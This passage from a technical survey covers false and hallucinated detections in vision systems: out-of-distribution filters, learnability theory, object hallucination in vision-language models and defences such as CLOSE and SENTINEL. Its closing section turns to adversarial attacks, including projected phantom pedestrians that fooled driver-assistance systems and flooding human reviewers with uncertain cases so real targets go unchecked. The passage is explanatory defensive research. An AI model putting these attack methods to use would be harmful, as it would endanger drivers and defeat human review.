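Test sets for classifiers have the same problem. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) cites an audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found that more than half the images in some popular out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet showed objects from known classes.

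He and colleagues built two replacement sets of 1,000 images each. The near-OoD set shows objects that resemble the known classes, while the far-OoD set shows quite different objects or plain backgrounds. To exclude known objects, they gave the names of the known classes to YOLOE, a detector that accepts text prompts, and discarded every image in which it found a known object. This screening probably leaves too few of the most deceptive objects in the sets, because it also discards images in which YOLOE mistakes a foreign object for a known one. Known objects that YOLOE misses can also remain unless a person checks the images.

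### Teaching similar objects as background

Because filters let through so many false detections, He and colleagues also changed the detector. They collected about 2,000 pictures of objects that resemble the known classes but do not belong to them, and continued training the detector on these together with its original training images. The new pictures carry no boxes. Any object the detector reports in them counts as an error, which teaches it to treat such objects as background. The classification loss becomes

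$$L = L_{\text{original}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{similar}},$$

where $L_{\text{original}}$ is the usual loss on the original images, $L_{\text{similar}}$ is the loss on the foreign objects, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. With the common cross-entropy loss, a score of $s$ on a foreign object costs $-\ln(1-s)$. A score of 0.9 therefore costs 2.30, and a score of 0.1 costs only 0.11.

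A language model suggested the foreign categories, and the pictures came from a different collection than the test images, so training included no test categories. The table gives the number of false detections on each set of 1,000 test images.

| Detector and test set | Original | With kNN filter | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with kNN filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO, driving, near-OoD | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
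| YOLO, driving, far-OoD | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |
| YOLO, everyday, near-OoD | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| YOLO, everyday, far-OoD | 440 | 174 | 131 | 60 |
| Faster R-CNN, driving, near-OoD | 2,576 | 1,302 | 394 | 207 |
| RT-DETR, driving, near-OoD | 3,145 | 1,952 | 967 | 525 |

For YOLO on driving scenes, fine-tuning lowered mean average precision on the known classes by about one point, from about 26. Fine-tuning alone beat the filter alone in every row of the table, and combining them was better still. However, the filter let through 60% of the near-OoD driving detections after fine-tuning, up from 52% before, presumably because fine-tuning had already removed the easy ones. Comparing only FPR95 values would therefore wrongly suggest that fine-tuning had made things worse.

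The original near-OoD detections had an average score of 0.46, so a stricter score threshold would also have removed many of them, though it would have lost some real targets. The average fell to 0.29 during fine-tuning. In one image, the detector initially reported several sheep as known objects, with scores of up to 0.78. After four passes through the training data, most of these detections were gone, and the rest scored between 0.2 and 0.3.

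Pictures of similar objects also reduce errors on very different ones. He and colleagues looked for an explanation in saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a detection. Many false bird detections occurred in scenes full of green foliage, and the maps highlighted the leaves. The detector had apparently learned to associate trees with birds. After fine-tuning, the maps concentrated more on the objects themselves. The researchers suggest that the new pictures trained the detector not to rely on the background alone.

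Choosing foreign objects from categories closer in meaning to the known classes removed more false detections but lowered accuracy slightly more. With the three closest categories for each class, the driving detector made 143 near-OoD errors and had a mean average precision of 24.6, compared with 226 errors and 25.2 for the three most distant.

Some errors remained despite both defences. The everyday detector still labelled a white tiger cub "cat", a monkey on grass "bird", an offshore drilling platform "boat" and a clothed sculpture of a bear "person". Errors like these will probably persist because the objects share their shape or surroundings with a known class.

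### An unusual bird and an unknown animal

Filters rely on the assumption that unfamiliar-looking objects do not belong to the known classes, which can fail for birds of rare shapes or colours. He and colleagues found that the filter often scored such birds as very foreign, sometimes more so than most of the truly foreign objects. To keep 95% of familiar detections, the threshold had to be loose enough to accept many of these birds, and it let in foreign objects too. When they removed unusual objects from the test data, the kNN filter's FPR95 for the everyday classes fell from 54% to 45% on the older OoD images.

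That improvement does not carry over to real use, because the unusual birds are still birds and a threshold chosen without them will reject them. A car's detector might likewise reject a person in a carnival costume or someone carrying a large mirror. The table's count of 80 false detections also corresponds to the FPR95 measured without unusual objects. With those objects included, the count would be 93.

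It isn't always clear which objects are foreign. He et al. list penguins among the foreign objects in supposedly familiar images, but PASCAL-VOC has a bird class, so whether a penguin is foreign depends on how the annotators understood that class.

Unknown animals on a road are a harder problem. The driving detector often labelled horses "pedestrian". He and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 pictures of horses, and the number of false pedestrians in the remaining horse pictures fell from over 1,000 to about 300. For cattle and monkeys, false detections fell by more than 70%. In a test with varying numbers of pictures, 64 removed over 60% of the false detections and 200 removed over 80%. A company that discovers such a confusion after release can therefore correct much of it with little data.

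But a car has to avoid a horse, and the wrong label "pedestrian" would still have made it brake. Once the detector treats the horse as background, the planning software receives no report of it unless another part of the system detects it. He and colleagues were trying to prevent emergency braking for pedestrians who are not there, which is a real danger when the detector mistakes a shadow for a person. Their counts of false detections fall by the same amount whether the removed box was around a shadow or a cow.

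The filter is safer in this respect, because it changes the label to "OoD" and can leave the box in place. The car's software would then receive a report of an unidentified object on the road. Open-world detectors go further and have a label for unknown objects. Fine-tuning removes the box, so it suits uses in which foreign objects are harmless, such as a school's gun detector, which should treat umbrellas and crisp bags as background. It is less suitable for a car, whose detector needs some way to report obstacles of any kind.

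Suppression can also remove known targets. Faster R-CNN has a background class, but the usual software ignores it when choosing the final label. He et al. discarded every detection for which "background" was the most probable class. On driving images, precision rose from 61% to 76% and recall fell from 72% to 64%. The discarded detections were mostly false, but some were of real cars that were distant or partly hidden. Mean average precision fell by only about one point, so it barely reflected the additional misses.

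Fine-tuning YOLO did not noticeably reduce its recall on small or heavily hidden objects, but the researchers point out that the original detector had little performance to lose. Its mean average precision was below 3 on small objects and below 7 on hidden ones. These figures do not test whether the method would make a better detector miss distant pedestrians.

### What is learnable without foreign examples

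Better filters might solve these problems, but there are mathematical limits on what any filter can learn from familiar examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, a paper that won an award at the NeurIPS conference, worked out several of them. They measured a model's total error as

$$R_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}},$$

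where $R_{\text{in}}$ is the error on familiar inputs, $R_{\text{out}}$ is the error on foreign ones, and $\alpha$ is the share of foreign inputs in use. They call OoD detection learnable if some training method, given only familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest possible error as the examples accumulate. It has to do so for every combination of familiar and foreign data under consideration.

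Fang and colleagues proved that this is impossible if the combinations are unrestricted. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same kind of input can be either familiar or foreign. Suppose dark four-legged shapes at dusk make up 10% of a detector's familiar inputs, where they are horses, and 30% of its foreign inputs, where they are other animals. Accepting all such shapes adds $0.3\alpha$ to the total error, and rejecting them adds $0.1(1-\alpha)$, so accepting is better only if $\alpha$ is below 0.25. The training images contain no foreign animals, so the detector cannot learn either $\alpha$ or the 30% from them.

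The difficulty does not come only from the unknown share $\alpha$. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to the AUROC, the probability that a filter ranks a random familiar input above a random foreign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. This measure does not depend on $\alpha$, but similar impossibility results still hold.

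Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and an input in a gap could be an unusual bird or a foreign object. For standard networks with softmax or energy filters, the 2022 paper proved that OoD detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, each with 256 possible levels, so no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible images.

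The results are more favourable for far-OoD inputs, which lie at least some fixed distance $\tau$ from every familiar input. Under suitable conditions, the kNN filter approaches the best possible performance for these inputs as the training set grows. For near-OoD inputs, Fang and colleagues leave the question open and note that overlap may make the task unlearnable. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

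Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought this theory was too pessimistic, given how well filters do on many benchmarks. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the number of examples a method needs may depend on the unknown data, instead of being capped in advance. Even then, the absence of overlap did not guarantee learnability, which disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper. With a gap of $\tau$, however, OOD detection became learnable without the earlier restrictions on the spread of the familiar data.

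Their method accepts an input only if no foreign input could be there. With a gap of $\tau$, it accepts everything within distance $\tau$ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts a foreign object. Its only errors are rejecting familiar objects that lie too far from the examples, such as the unusual bird, and these become rarer as the training set grows. A detector with this guarantee against hallucinations will therefore miss some real objects, at least until the training data are extensive. The guarantee also requires a real gap between familiar and foreign inputs, which nobody can verify for objects nobody has collected.

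### The objection that filters measure the wrong thing

The theory treats a filter as a general learning method. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to how real filters use a trained classifier. Output-based filters measure whether the model is unsure which known label to choose, and feature-based filters measure whether an input produces unusual features. Neither measurement shows whether the input comes from outside the known classes, and Li and colleagues argue that small changes to these methods cannot fix the problem.

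Researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from trucks does not require the features that separate cats from dogs, so the network had not learned them. The Mahalanobis filter reached an AUROC of 0.537 on the dogs, barely better than guessing. Uncertainty is also an unreliable sign that an object is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label, which makes a model unsure even though the photographs are familiar. Output-based filters separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, the average FPR95 of such filters was over 60%.

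To find out whether better filters could help, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images. No real filter has this advantage, so any errors the classifier still makes come from features that don't distinguish the two. Even with features from the largest model they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, the classifier's error was more than 5% on a difficult set. The rest of the filters' error came largely from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis filter by more than 10 points on average, but the best selection for one kind of foreign image made the filter worse on others.

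The argument also applies to ensembles, whose epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar examples accumulate, even though foreign objects remain just as unfamiliar. In one experiment with three classes, more training data made an estimate of epistemic uncertainty less useful for finding out-of-distribution (OoD) inputs.

Li and colleagues are sceptical of training on foreign examples too. They trained a small network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an extra "unseen" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as foreign, because they resemble cups, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A related method, outlier exposure, trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it receives a foreign image. It improved OoD detection on most test sets with new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10%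 on altered images of familiar things. This would be a bad trade-off for a car, whose detector should still recognise pedestrians in fog.

The results from He and colleagues partly counter the argument about training. Their foreign pictures covered many categories instead of two, and false detections fell by 87% on far-OoD driving images that did not resemble those pictures. Training on a broad enough collection evidently can help with other objects too. The detectors also had an advantage over Li's classifiers because detectors already learn to separate objects from background. But the evidence is incomplete because the new test sets probably leave out some of the most deceptive objects.

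Balachandran, an independent researcher, responds to the separate claim that the errors are irreducible. In a benchmark of scanned documents, one filter had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The benchmark treated memos as foreign, although the model had trained on memos and the filter's reference data included them. Removing memos from both raised the AUROC to 0.911. A bad score may therefore come from a badly built test rather than a limit on OoD detection. However, this fault seems uncommon in standard benchmarks. Balachandran checked 24 pairs of familiar and foreign datasets and got only one warning, for a pair that was difficult but not faulty.

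The same preprint also supports Li and colleagues. In 19 settings without the fault, a classifier trained with foreign examples separated familiar from foreign inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No filter trained only on familiar data matched this performance. The model contained the necessary information, but the filters had no means of identifying which part of it mattered.

The objection is strong against treating a filter as proof that an object is familiar, but weaker against using one to reduce errors, because a filter with no guarantee still removed nearly half of the false detections in the driving tests. Li and colleagues accept that an "anything else" class can work if its training examples represent the inputs the model will receive, which they consider unrealistic for driving. It is more realistic for a school, where students mostly carry the same few dozen kinds of object.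 A supplier could photograph phones, umbrellas, drink bottles and crisp bags in many hands and train a gun detector to ignore them. The supplier would then need to test the detector with real and replica guns held in the same positions, to check that it had not learned to ignore those too.

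## Objects invented by vision-language models

A supplier needs labelled pictures of guns to build an ordinary gun detector, but an operator using a vision-language model can type "gun" and start searching at once. Two types of model allow this, and both can report objects that are not there. An open-vocabulary detector draws boxes around regions that match the typed name and scores each box. A generative model, such as LLaVA or Qwen-VL, describes the image or answers questions about it in sentences, and software can pick out the objects it names.

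### Matching regions to a typed name

An open-vocabulary detector converts each image region into a list of numbers $v$ and the typed name into another list $t$ of the same length. It builds on models such as CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to give matching images and texts similar lists. The score depends on the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$s = \frac{v \cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}.$$

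If each list had only two numbers, a region at (3, 4) and a name at (4, 3) would have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. If the name were at (4, −3), the cosine would be 0. Real lists are much longer, and each detector uses a learned step to turn the cosine into a score between 0 and 1.

The cosine measures how closely a region resembles the words. Some region always matches best, even if the image contains nothing of the kind, and only the threshold keeps the detector from reporting it. If an operator types "gun" and the image shows a student carrying an umbrella, the umbrella could well be the best match. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* that background textures, neighbouring objects and overly large boxes can also score highly.

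Confidence scores for real objects depend on more than whether the detector has found them. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, tested three detectors on 640 image–category pairs from COCO, using the same form of query for each. They classed objects with an area below 32 × 32 pixels as small and those of at least 96 × 96 as large.

| Detector | Average score, small objects | Average score, large objects |
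|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| OWL-ViT | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| YOLO-World | 0.15 | 0.62 |

The wording of the query had a similar effect. For the same large objects in the same boxes, GroundingDINO's average score fell from 0.40 for a specific query such as "a dog" to 0.19 for "an object". A large object with a vague query therefore scored about the same as a small object with a specific query.

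Soon and Hsieh trace the size effect to averaging. A detector averages features over a region's pixels, and with fewer pixels more noise remains, which turns $v$ away from its proper direction. If $\theta$ is the angle without noise, $a$ the region's area and $\kappa$ the noise level, the expected score is roughly

$$\cos\theta\left(1 - \frac{\kappa}{2a}\right).$$

Doubling the area halves the loss. The formula assumes the noise is small, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

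A single confidence threshold treats near and distant objects differently. GroundingDINO found half of the large objects at a threshold of 0.476, but needed a threshold of 0.129 to find half of the small ones. A gun at the far end of a corridor covers few pixels, and an operator who lowers the threshold to detect it will also admit more false boxes around large objects.

Higher scores for large objects would be appropriate if the detector were right about them more often, so calibration also has to be compared by size. Averaged over score bins, the scores were 38 points too low for small objects and 21 points too low for large ones. But the expected calibration error, which is weighted by bin size, was almost equal, at 10.2 and 11.0 points, so the largest errors on small objects must be in score ranges with few detections. The study clearly shows that scores vary with size, but is weaker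 evidence that scores for small objects are worse calibrated overall.

Soon and Hsieh also tried a correction that raises the scores of small objects, for example from 0.18 to 0.26. In images with both small and large objects, small objects' share of the ten highest-scoring detections rose from 34.7% to 41.5%. Average precision fell from 0.500 to 0.476 because the correction also raised the scores of false boxes.

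### How absent objects get into a description

A generative model cuts the image into patches and turns them into image tokens, lists of numbers that its language model can process like words. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 image tokens per image. The language model then writes one piece of text at a time, based on the image tokens and everything written so far. It learned from its training captions which objects tend to occur together, so the text already written can make it likely to mention an absent object, as with the fork beside the plate of broccoli.

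Vision-language models are more likely to invent objects in longer descriptions. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* that 21% of LLaVA-1.5's captions named an absent object when the limit was 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and 47% did when it was 128. One invented object can also lead to others. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* that removing invented objects from the second sentence of a caption made later sentences less likely to contain any.

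Misleading parts of the image can also contribute to invented objects. *EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a photograph of a fruit stand with bananas and kiwis, in which LLaVA reported apples and oranges. Che, Liu and colleagues examined the model's attention weights, which determine how much each image token contributes to the next word. When they blanked just three of the tokens with the most weight, the apples and oranges disappeared from the description and the kiwis appeared.

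### What CHAIR and POPE measure

Most studies of invented objects use CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced for captions. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions naming an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

Suppose one photograph shows a man, a dog and a frisbee, and another shows a cup and a bowl. A model captions them "A man throws a frisbee to his dog beside a bench" and "A cup next to a bowl". The bench is the only one of the six mentioned objects that is not in the photographs, so CHAIR$_i$ is 17%. One of the two captions mentions an invented object, so CHAIR$_s$ is 50%.

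A model that wrote only "A man" and "A cup" would score a perfect 0% on both versions, although it left out three of the five objects. CHAIR does not count misses, so it should be reported with recall. It also covers only a fixed list of objects and matches words literally. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, checked the 440 hallucinations that the official CHAIR program counted in 500 captions by Qwen3-VL-8B and found that 127 were miscounts, such as the colour "orange" counted as a fruit or "seated" counted as a seat.

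POPE asks yes-or-no questions instead, such as "Is there a bench in the image?" It usually asks about roughly equal numbers of present and absent objects. The absent ones can be random, popular (common in the dataset as a whole) or adversarial (often found with the objects in the picture). For the first photograph, a tester might ask about the man, the dog, the frisbee, a bench, a car and a fork. A model that answers yes to only the first four is wrong about the bench, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%.

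POPE penalises misses, but it tests only the objects named in its questions, so a good result does not show what a model will add to a description unprompted. Wang and Lai asked models separately about each object the models had named, and the models answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects they had invented. A model can therefore correctly answer a POPE question by saying that an image contains no bench, and still mention a bench in its caption. POPE's questions also cover present and absent objects equally often so, as with other balanced tests, accuracy is a poor guide to alarms about rare targets.

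### Whether "there is no dog" counts

CHAIR checks which objects a caption mentions but doesn't account for negation. If a model writes "there is no dog" about a picture without a dog, CHAIR counts "dog" as a hallucination even though the sentence is true. If the picture does contain a dog, CHAIR counts the word as correct even though the sentence is false. The second error is worse for safety uses because it hides a missed object.

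Hsu and colleagues measured how often such mentions distort the results. They collected 25,497 object mentions from captions by five models and had GPT-4o judge from the text alone whether each one asserted that the object was present. Two human annotators checked 250 of these and agreed with GPT-4o on about 91% of them on average. The mentions that did not assert an object's presence fell into four groups: denials ("no cars are visible"), hedges ("possibly a remote control"), purposes ("a bridge for people to cross") and depictions ("a painting of a ship").

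CHAIR counted 46% to 54% of these mentions as hallucinations, depending on the model, and 30% to 68% of the denials. For the four newer models, it also caught only 64% to 74% of the real hallucinations. THRONE, which uses a language model to judge what a caption implies, miscounted only 0% to 14% of the denials but still counted more than half of the hedges as hallucinations.

Programs for detecting hallucinations have the same weakness. Hsu and colleagues set each program to flag 10% of the mentions in which a model correctly said an object was present. At that setting, the programs flagged between 11% and 80% of the mentions that didn't claim an object was present. One program that used only the text flagged 46% to 60% of them. These programs evidently respond in part to how models write about absent objects, whether or not the models claim the objects are present.

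For LLaVA-1.5, adding 20 non-assertive mentions to the training data halved the false flags. The newer models needed five to ten times as many for a comparable correction, and the programs then caught fewer real hallucinations.

A denial such as "There is no dog" should not count as a hallucination. A measure that penalised denials would be badly misleading for radiology reports, where doctors routinely list what they did not find. Hedges are less clear, because the right treatment depends on the use. "Possibly a gun" is not a definite claim that a gun is present, but a school would want a reviewer to look at the image, and if the object is an umbrella, the alert is still a false alarm.

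### Reading the model's internal signals

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input and estimates whether the word the model has just written is correct. Many probes rely on attention, on the theory that a model draws less on the image when it invents something. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows that average attention can be misleading, because attention to the image falls as a caption goes on and invented objects tend to come later.

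Zohrabi and colleagues found Simpson's paradox in 5,000 captions by LLaVA-1.5. Invented objects received more attention than real ones at the same position in a caption, but less on average. As a hypothetical example, suppose real objects receive attention of 0.30 early in a caption and 0.10 late, while invented ones receive 0.32 and 0.12. If 80% of real objects come early and 80% of invented ones come late, the average is 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for invented ones, even though invented objects receive more attention at each position.

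Their method, HaloProbe, therefore separates two kinds of evidence. One network estimates the probability $f$ that an object is real from detailed attention and confidence signals, after training on data balanced so that position and repetition give nothing away. Another estimates the probability $g$ from only the object's position in the caption and how often it occurs. Bayes' rule combines them:

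$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}.$$

If $f$ is 0.6 and the object comes early, with $g = 0.9$, the result is 0.93. If it comes late, with $g = 0.5$, the result stays at 0.6.

On LLaVA-1.5, HaloProbe classified 90% of objects correctly, but labelling every object as real would be correct for over 84%. Its AUROC of 0.935 is better evidence that it separates real objects from hallucinated ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues had GPT-5 delete the flagged objects from each caption, CHAIR scores fell greatly and the balance of precision and recall changed little.

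Much of that benefit came from position and repetition. Without them, an average of 36% of captions still contained an invented object, compared with 19% for the full method. These clues work well for everyday captions but carry no information about the particular image, so a real pistol that a model mentions once, at the end of a long description, would start with a low $g$.

Song and colleagues instead divide the image into semantic classes, such as sofa, dog and floor, and measure how widely a word's attention spreads over them, using entropy scaled from 0 to 1. With four classes, attention of 94%, 2%, 2% and 2% gives an entropy of 0.21, and an even spread gives 1. Their reliability score multiplies the total attention on the image by one minus this entropy. On LLaVA-1.5 it reached an AUROC of 0.766, against 0.749 for the best earlier method they tested. The total-attention term is open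 to the objection about position, but the spread of attention may be less affected.

The same measure can steer the model. As the model writes a caption, the method shifts widely spread attention towards the image regions that the model's attention units favour on average. This halved the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with invented objects, but recall of real objects fell from 78% to 68%. At a stronger setting, 1.4% of captions contained an invented object, but recall was 8.9% because the model had nearly stopped naming objects. Judged by CHAIR alone, this would have looked like an improvement.

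Song and colleagues also tried the method on a four-legged robot that used LLaVA-1.5 to choose where to walk. With a single target, the robot's success rate rose from 67% to 92%, and the average number of proposed targets not in the scene fell from 0.92 to 0.25 per run. The trial covered only four indoor scenes, but it measured the robot's behaviour as well as the model's text output.

### Blanking the misleading image tokens

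EAZY, the method that Che and colleagues developed from the fruit-stand example, first identifies the few image tokens that contributed most to each object the model named. It blanks those tokens and has the model describe the image again. If an object is missing from the new description, EAZY treats it as invented. It then restores the image, blanks only the tokens linked to invented objects, and has the model produce a final description. For LLaVA-1.5, this meant blanking about nine of the 576 tokens.

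The test works because a real object is usually supported by many tokens, while an invented one often depends on a few. On 200 images chosen because they reliably caused hallucinations, blanking the top eight tokens removed about 80% of invented objects and 10% of real ones. The real objects that disappeared tended to be small or near the edge of the picture, and a child stepping into the road from the side may be both.

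### Checking with a separate detector

An independent detector can check a generative model's output, but a single score from an open-vocabulary detector is unreliable. Ren and colleagues therefore give OWL-ViT four wordings of each query, such as "dog", "a photo of dog", "an image containing dog" and "dog in the scene". A real dog should score reasonably well under all four and appear in the same place each time.

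The method averages the four best scores to get a semantic score, $S_{\text{sem}}$. Its spatial score, $S_{\text{spa}}$, multiplies the share of queries whose boxes coincide, the average overlap of those boxes, and the margin by which each beat its closest competitor. The final score is $\sqrt{S_{\text{sem}} \times S_{\text{spa}}}$, so a low value for either one lowers it. For example, if the semantic score is 0.3 and three of the four boxes coincide, with an overlap of 0.8 and a margin of 0.7, the spatial score is 0.42 and the final score is 0.35. With the same semantic score but scattered boxes, the final score is only about 0.1.

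LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose from 79.9% to 83.1%. Its accuracy on the random questions fell from 90.3% to 88.5%, probably because the check rejected some real objects. These may have been small objects, since Soon and Hsieh found that this same version of OWL-ViT gave small objects an average score of only 0.09. A check based on its scores is therefore likely to delete distant objects first.

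Agreement between wordings is also weak protection against lookalikes. An umbrella that resembles a gun stays in the same place however the query is worded, so all four boxes may land on it. The method is better suited to removing objects that language alone suggested, because these have no stable location in the image.

### Training at the first invented sentence

The checks so far add work each time the model runs. SENTINEL, the method from Peng and colleagues, instead trains the model beforehand. The model writes several possible next sentences for a training image, and two open-vocabulary detectors search the image for every object the sentences mention. A sentence is a bad example if both detectors fail to find one of its objects, and a good example if both find all of them. The method ignores objects on which the detectors disagree. It then trains the model to make the good sentence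 more likely than the bad one, and adds the good sentence to the text before repeating the process. This teaches the model to avoid the first invented object, which could otherwise lead to others.

Training on 8,600 such pairs cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 responses containing a hallucination from 52.7% to 4.3% on the Object HalBench benchmark. On the AMBER benchmark, the share fell from 35.5% to 14.6%, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the test. Accuracy on general questions about images hardly changed. Training that continued from sentences with invented objects worked less well, leaving hallucinations in 14.3% of responses on Object HalBench.

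The training labels come from GroundingDINO and YOLO-World, both of which give small objects low scores. If both miss a distant pedestrian, a true sentence about that pedestrian is used as a negative example, and the model learns to leave such people out. Requiring the two detectors to agree does not prevent this error, because they share the same weakness.

### Refusing a fixed share of objects

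CLOSE is based on the finding that models often answer "no" when asked about objects they have invented. Each time the model names a new object, the software asks it separately whether that object is in the image and records the probability of "yes". These probabilities separated real from invented objects with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. But no single threshold works for all models. To refuse 35% of mentions, Wang and Lai needed a threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

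CLOSE therefore combines the rank of the model's answer with the rank of a probe's score, compares the result with those of earlier mentions, and rejects the riskiest share $q$. It then removes the rejected word and bans it before the model continues. Models often reintroduce the object under another name, so CLOSE also checks for synonyms and misspellings.

| 500 COCO captions | Real objects named | Invented objects named |
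|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 1,232 | 431 |
| LLaVA-1.5, refusing 20% | 1,198 | 183 |
| LLaVA-1.5, refusing 50% | 826 | 19 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 1,212 | 440 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, refusing 20% | 1,173 | 192 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, refusing 35% | 1,027 | 137 |

Of the 137 remaining objects counted as invented, 123 were ones CHAIR had miscounted, so the method had removed nearly all the real errors it could. Refusing 20% was a good trade-off for both models, but at 50%, LLaVA-1.5 lost a third of the real objects.

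Wang and Lai call the method calibrated because its refusal rate stayed within 3.3 percentage points of the chosen rate in 18 test runs. This is different from calibrating scores, and it offers no guarantee about errors. If only two of every 100 objects a model names are invented, a verifier that refuses 20 of the 100 will delete at least 18 real objects. The right refusal rate depends on how often the model invents objects, which engineers have to measure on the images it will process in use.

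A more general problem with relying on a model's confidence is that it can change while the answer stays exactly the same, as Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. A score above the threshold therefore does not establish that the answer is correct.

### Results on old and new models

Most of this research relies on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023 that invents objects far more often than its successors. The table shows the share of captions that named an absent object, before and after each defence. The table omits SENTINEL because its main tests used other benchmarks and covered only LLaVA-1.5.

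| Defence | LLaVA-1.5 | Another model tested |
|---|---|---|
| HaloProbe with GPT-5 editing (Zohrabi and colleagues) | 51.6% → 17.6% | Qwen3-VL: 24.8% → 12.2% |
| Attention entropy (Song and colleagues) | 47.9% → 24.2% | Qwen2-VL: 31.6% → 21.9% |
| EAZY (Che and colleagues) | 49.6% → 38.8% | LLaVA-NeXT: 32.8% → 26.8% |
| Four queries to OWL-ViT (Ren and colleagues) | 49.4% → 32.8% | mPLUG-Owl2: 60.0% → 36.0% |
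| CLOSE, refusing 20% (Wang and Lai) | 50.0% → 29.2% | Qwen3-VL: 57.8% → 31.8% |

HaloProbe removed two-thirds of the faulty captions for LLaVA-1.5 but only half for Qwen3-VL. The attention entropy method removed about half for LLaVA-1.5 and less than a third for Qwen3-VL. CLOSE did about equally well on both models. HaloProbe and CLOSE have the strongest evidence of working on recent models, while the evidence for the OWL-ViT check and SENTINEL comes from old ones.

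Qwen3-VL starts at 24.8% in one set-up and 57.8% in the other, and caption length is a likely reason for the gap. Wang and Lai's captions averaged about 400 tokens, which gave the model many chances to name an object that wasn't in the image. Because the set-up affects the figures so much, comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, which are unreliable.

The models in the table are all small by current standards, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numerical values set in training). Most of the defences need access to a model's attention or other internal numbers. Customers who use a commercial model over the internet usually don't have that access, but they can still check the finished text with a separate detector.

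These studies counted objects such as dogs, forks and benches in everyday photographs. A hospital cannot infer from them how often a model would invent a nodule on a chest X-ray, or whether the same defences would remove it. An open-vocabulary detector that recognises forks may be little help in checking a nodule, and the order of objects in a holiday photo's caption does not predict the order of findings in a radiology report. The hospital would need to test the model and each defence on its own kind of scans, with findings that radiologists had confirmed, and count the real findings that each defence deleted.

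## False detections and false confidence caused on purpose

An attacker can deliberately cause the same errors that a detector makes by accident. In an adversarial attack, they give the detector an input designed to mislead it, such as an image with tiny pixel changes or a printed patch placed in front of the camera.

Attackers may have any of four aims. They may want a detector to report something that isn't there, such as a pedestrian on an empty road, so that a car brakes unnecessarily. They may want to hide a real object, such as a stop sign. They may change only the confidence score, so that people trust answers they shouldn't. Or they may make many ordinary cases look uncertain, so that reviewers can't check them all. Suppose reviewers can check 200 cases an hour, and a detector normally sends them 100, or 2% of its 5,000 hourly inputs. If an attack raises that share to 10%, reviewers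 receive 500 cases and leave 300 unchecked. Those 300 could include a real target whose image the attacker never altered.

### Why defences against natural errors can fail

Most defences against natural errors make errors rarer among inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses the input. A filter that stops half of all unfamiliar objects halves a car's accidental false detections, yet an attacker needs to try only about two objects to find one that gets past it.

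Calibration has the same weakness. Detections that a calibrated detector scores at 0.95 are still wrong about one time in 20, and an attacker can supply only inputs that cause those errors.

An uncertainty estimate does not solve the problem, because it is also calculated from the input, and an attacker can search for an input on which the detector is wrong and the estimated uncertainty is low. Members of an ensemble often disagree about a strange object that appears by chance, but a search can find one on which they all give the same wrong answer. The attacker does not always have to alter an image. Wu and colleagues point out that people can cause confident false detections with ordinary unfamiliar objects, without any access to the training data.

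### Phantom pedestrians and stop signs

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known early demonstration that used pictures of objects instead of altered pixels. It showed that two commercial driver assistance systems, the Mobileye 630 and the one in the Tesla Model X, reacted to briefly displayed images as if they were real objects. On a closed road, the Tesla slowed from 18 to 14 miles per hour for a projected pedestrian, although it had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. In another test, it stopped for a stop sign that appeared for half a second in a video advertisement.

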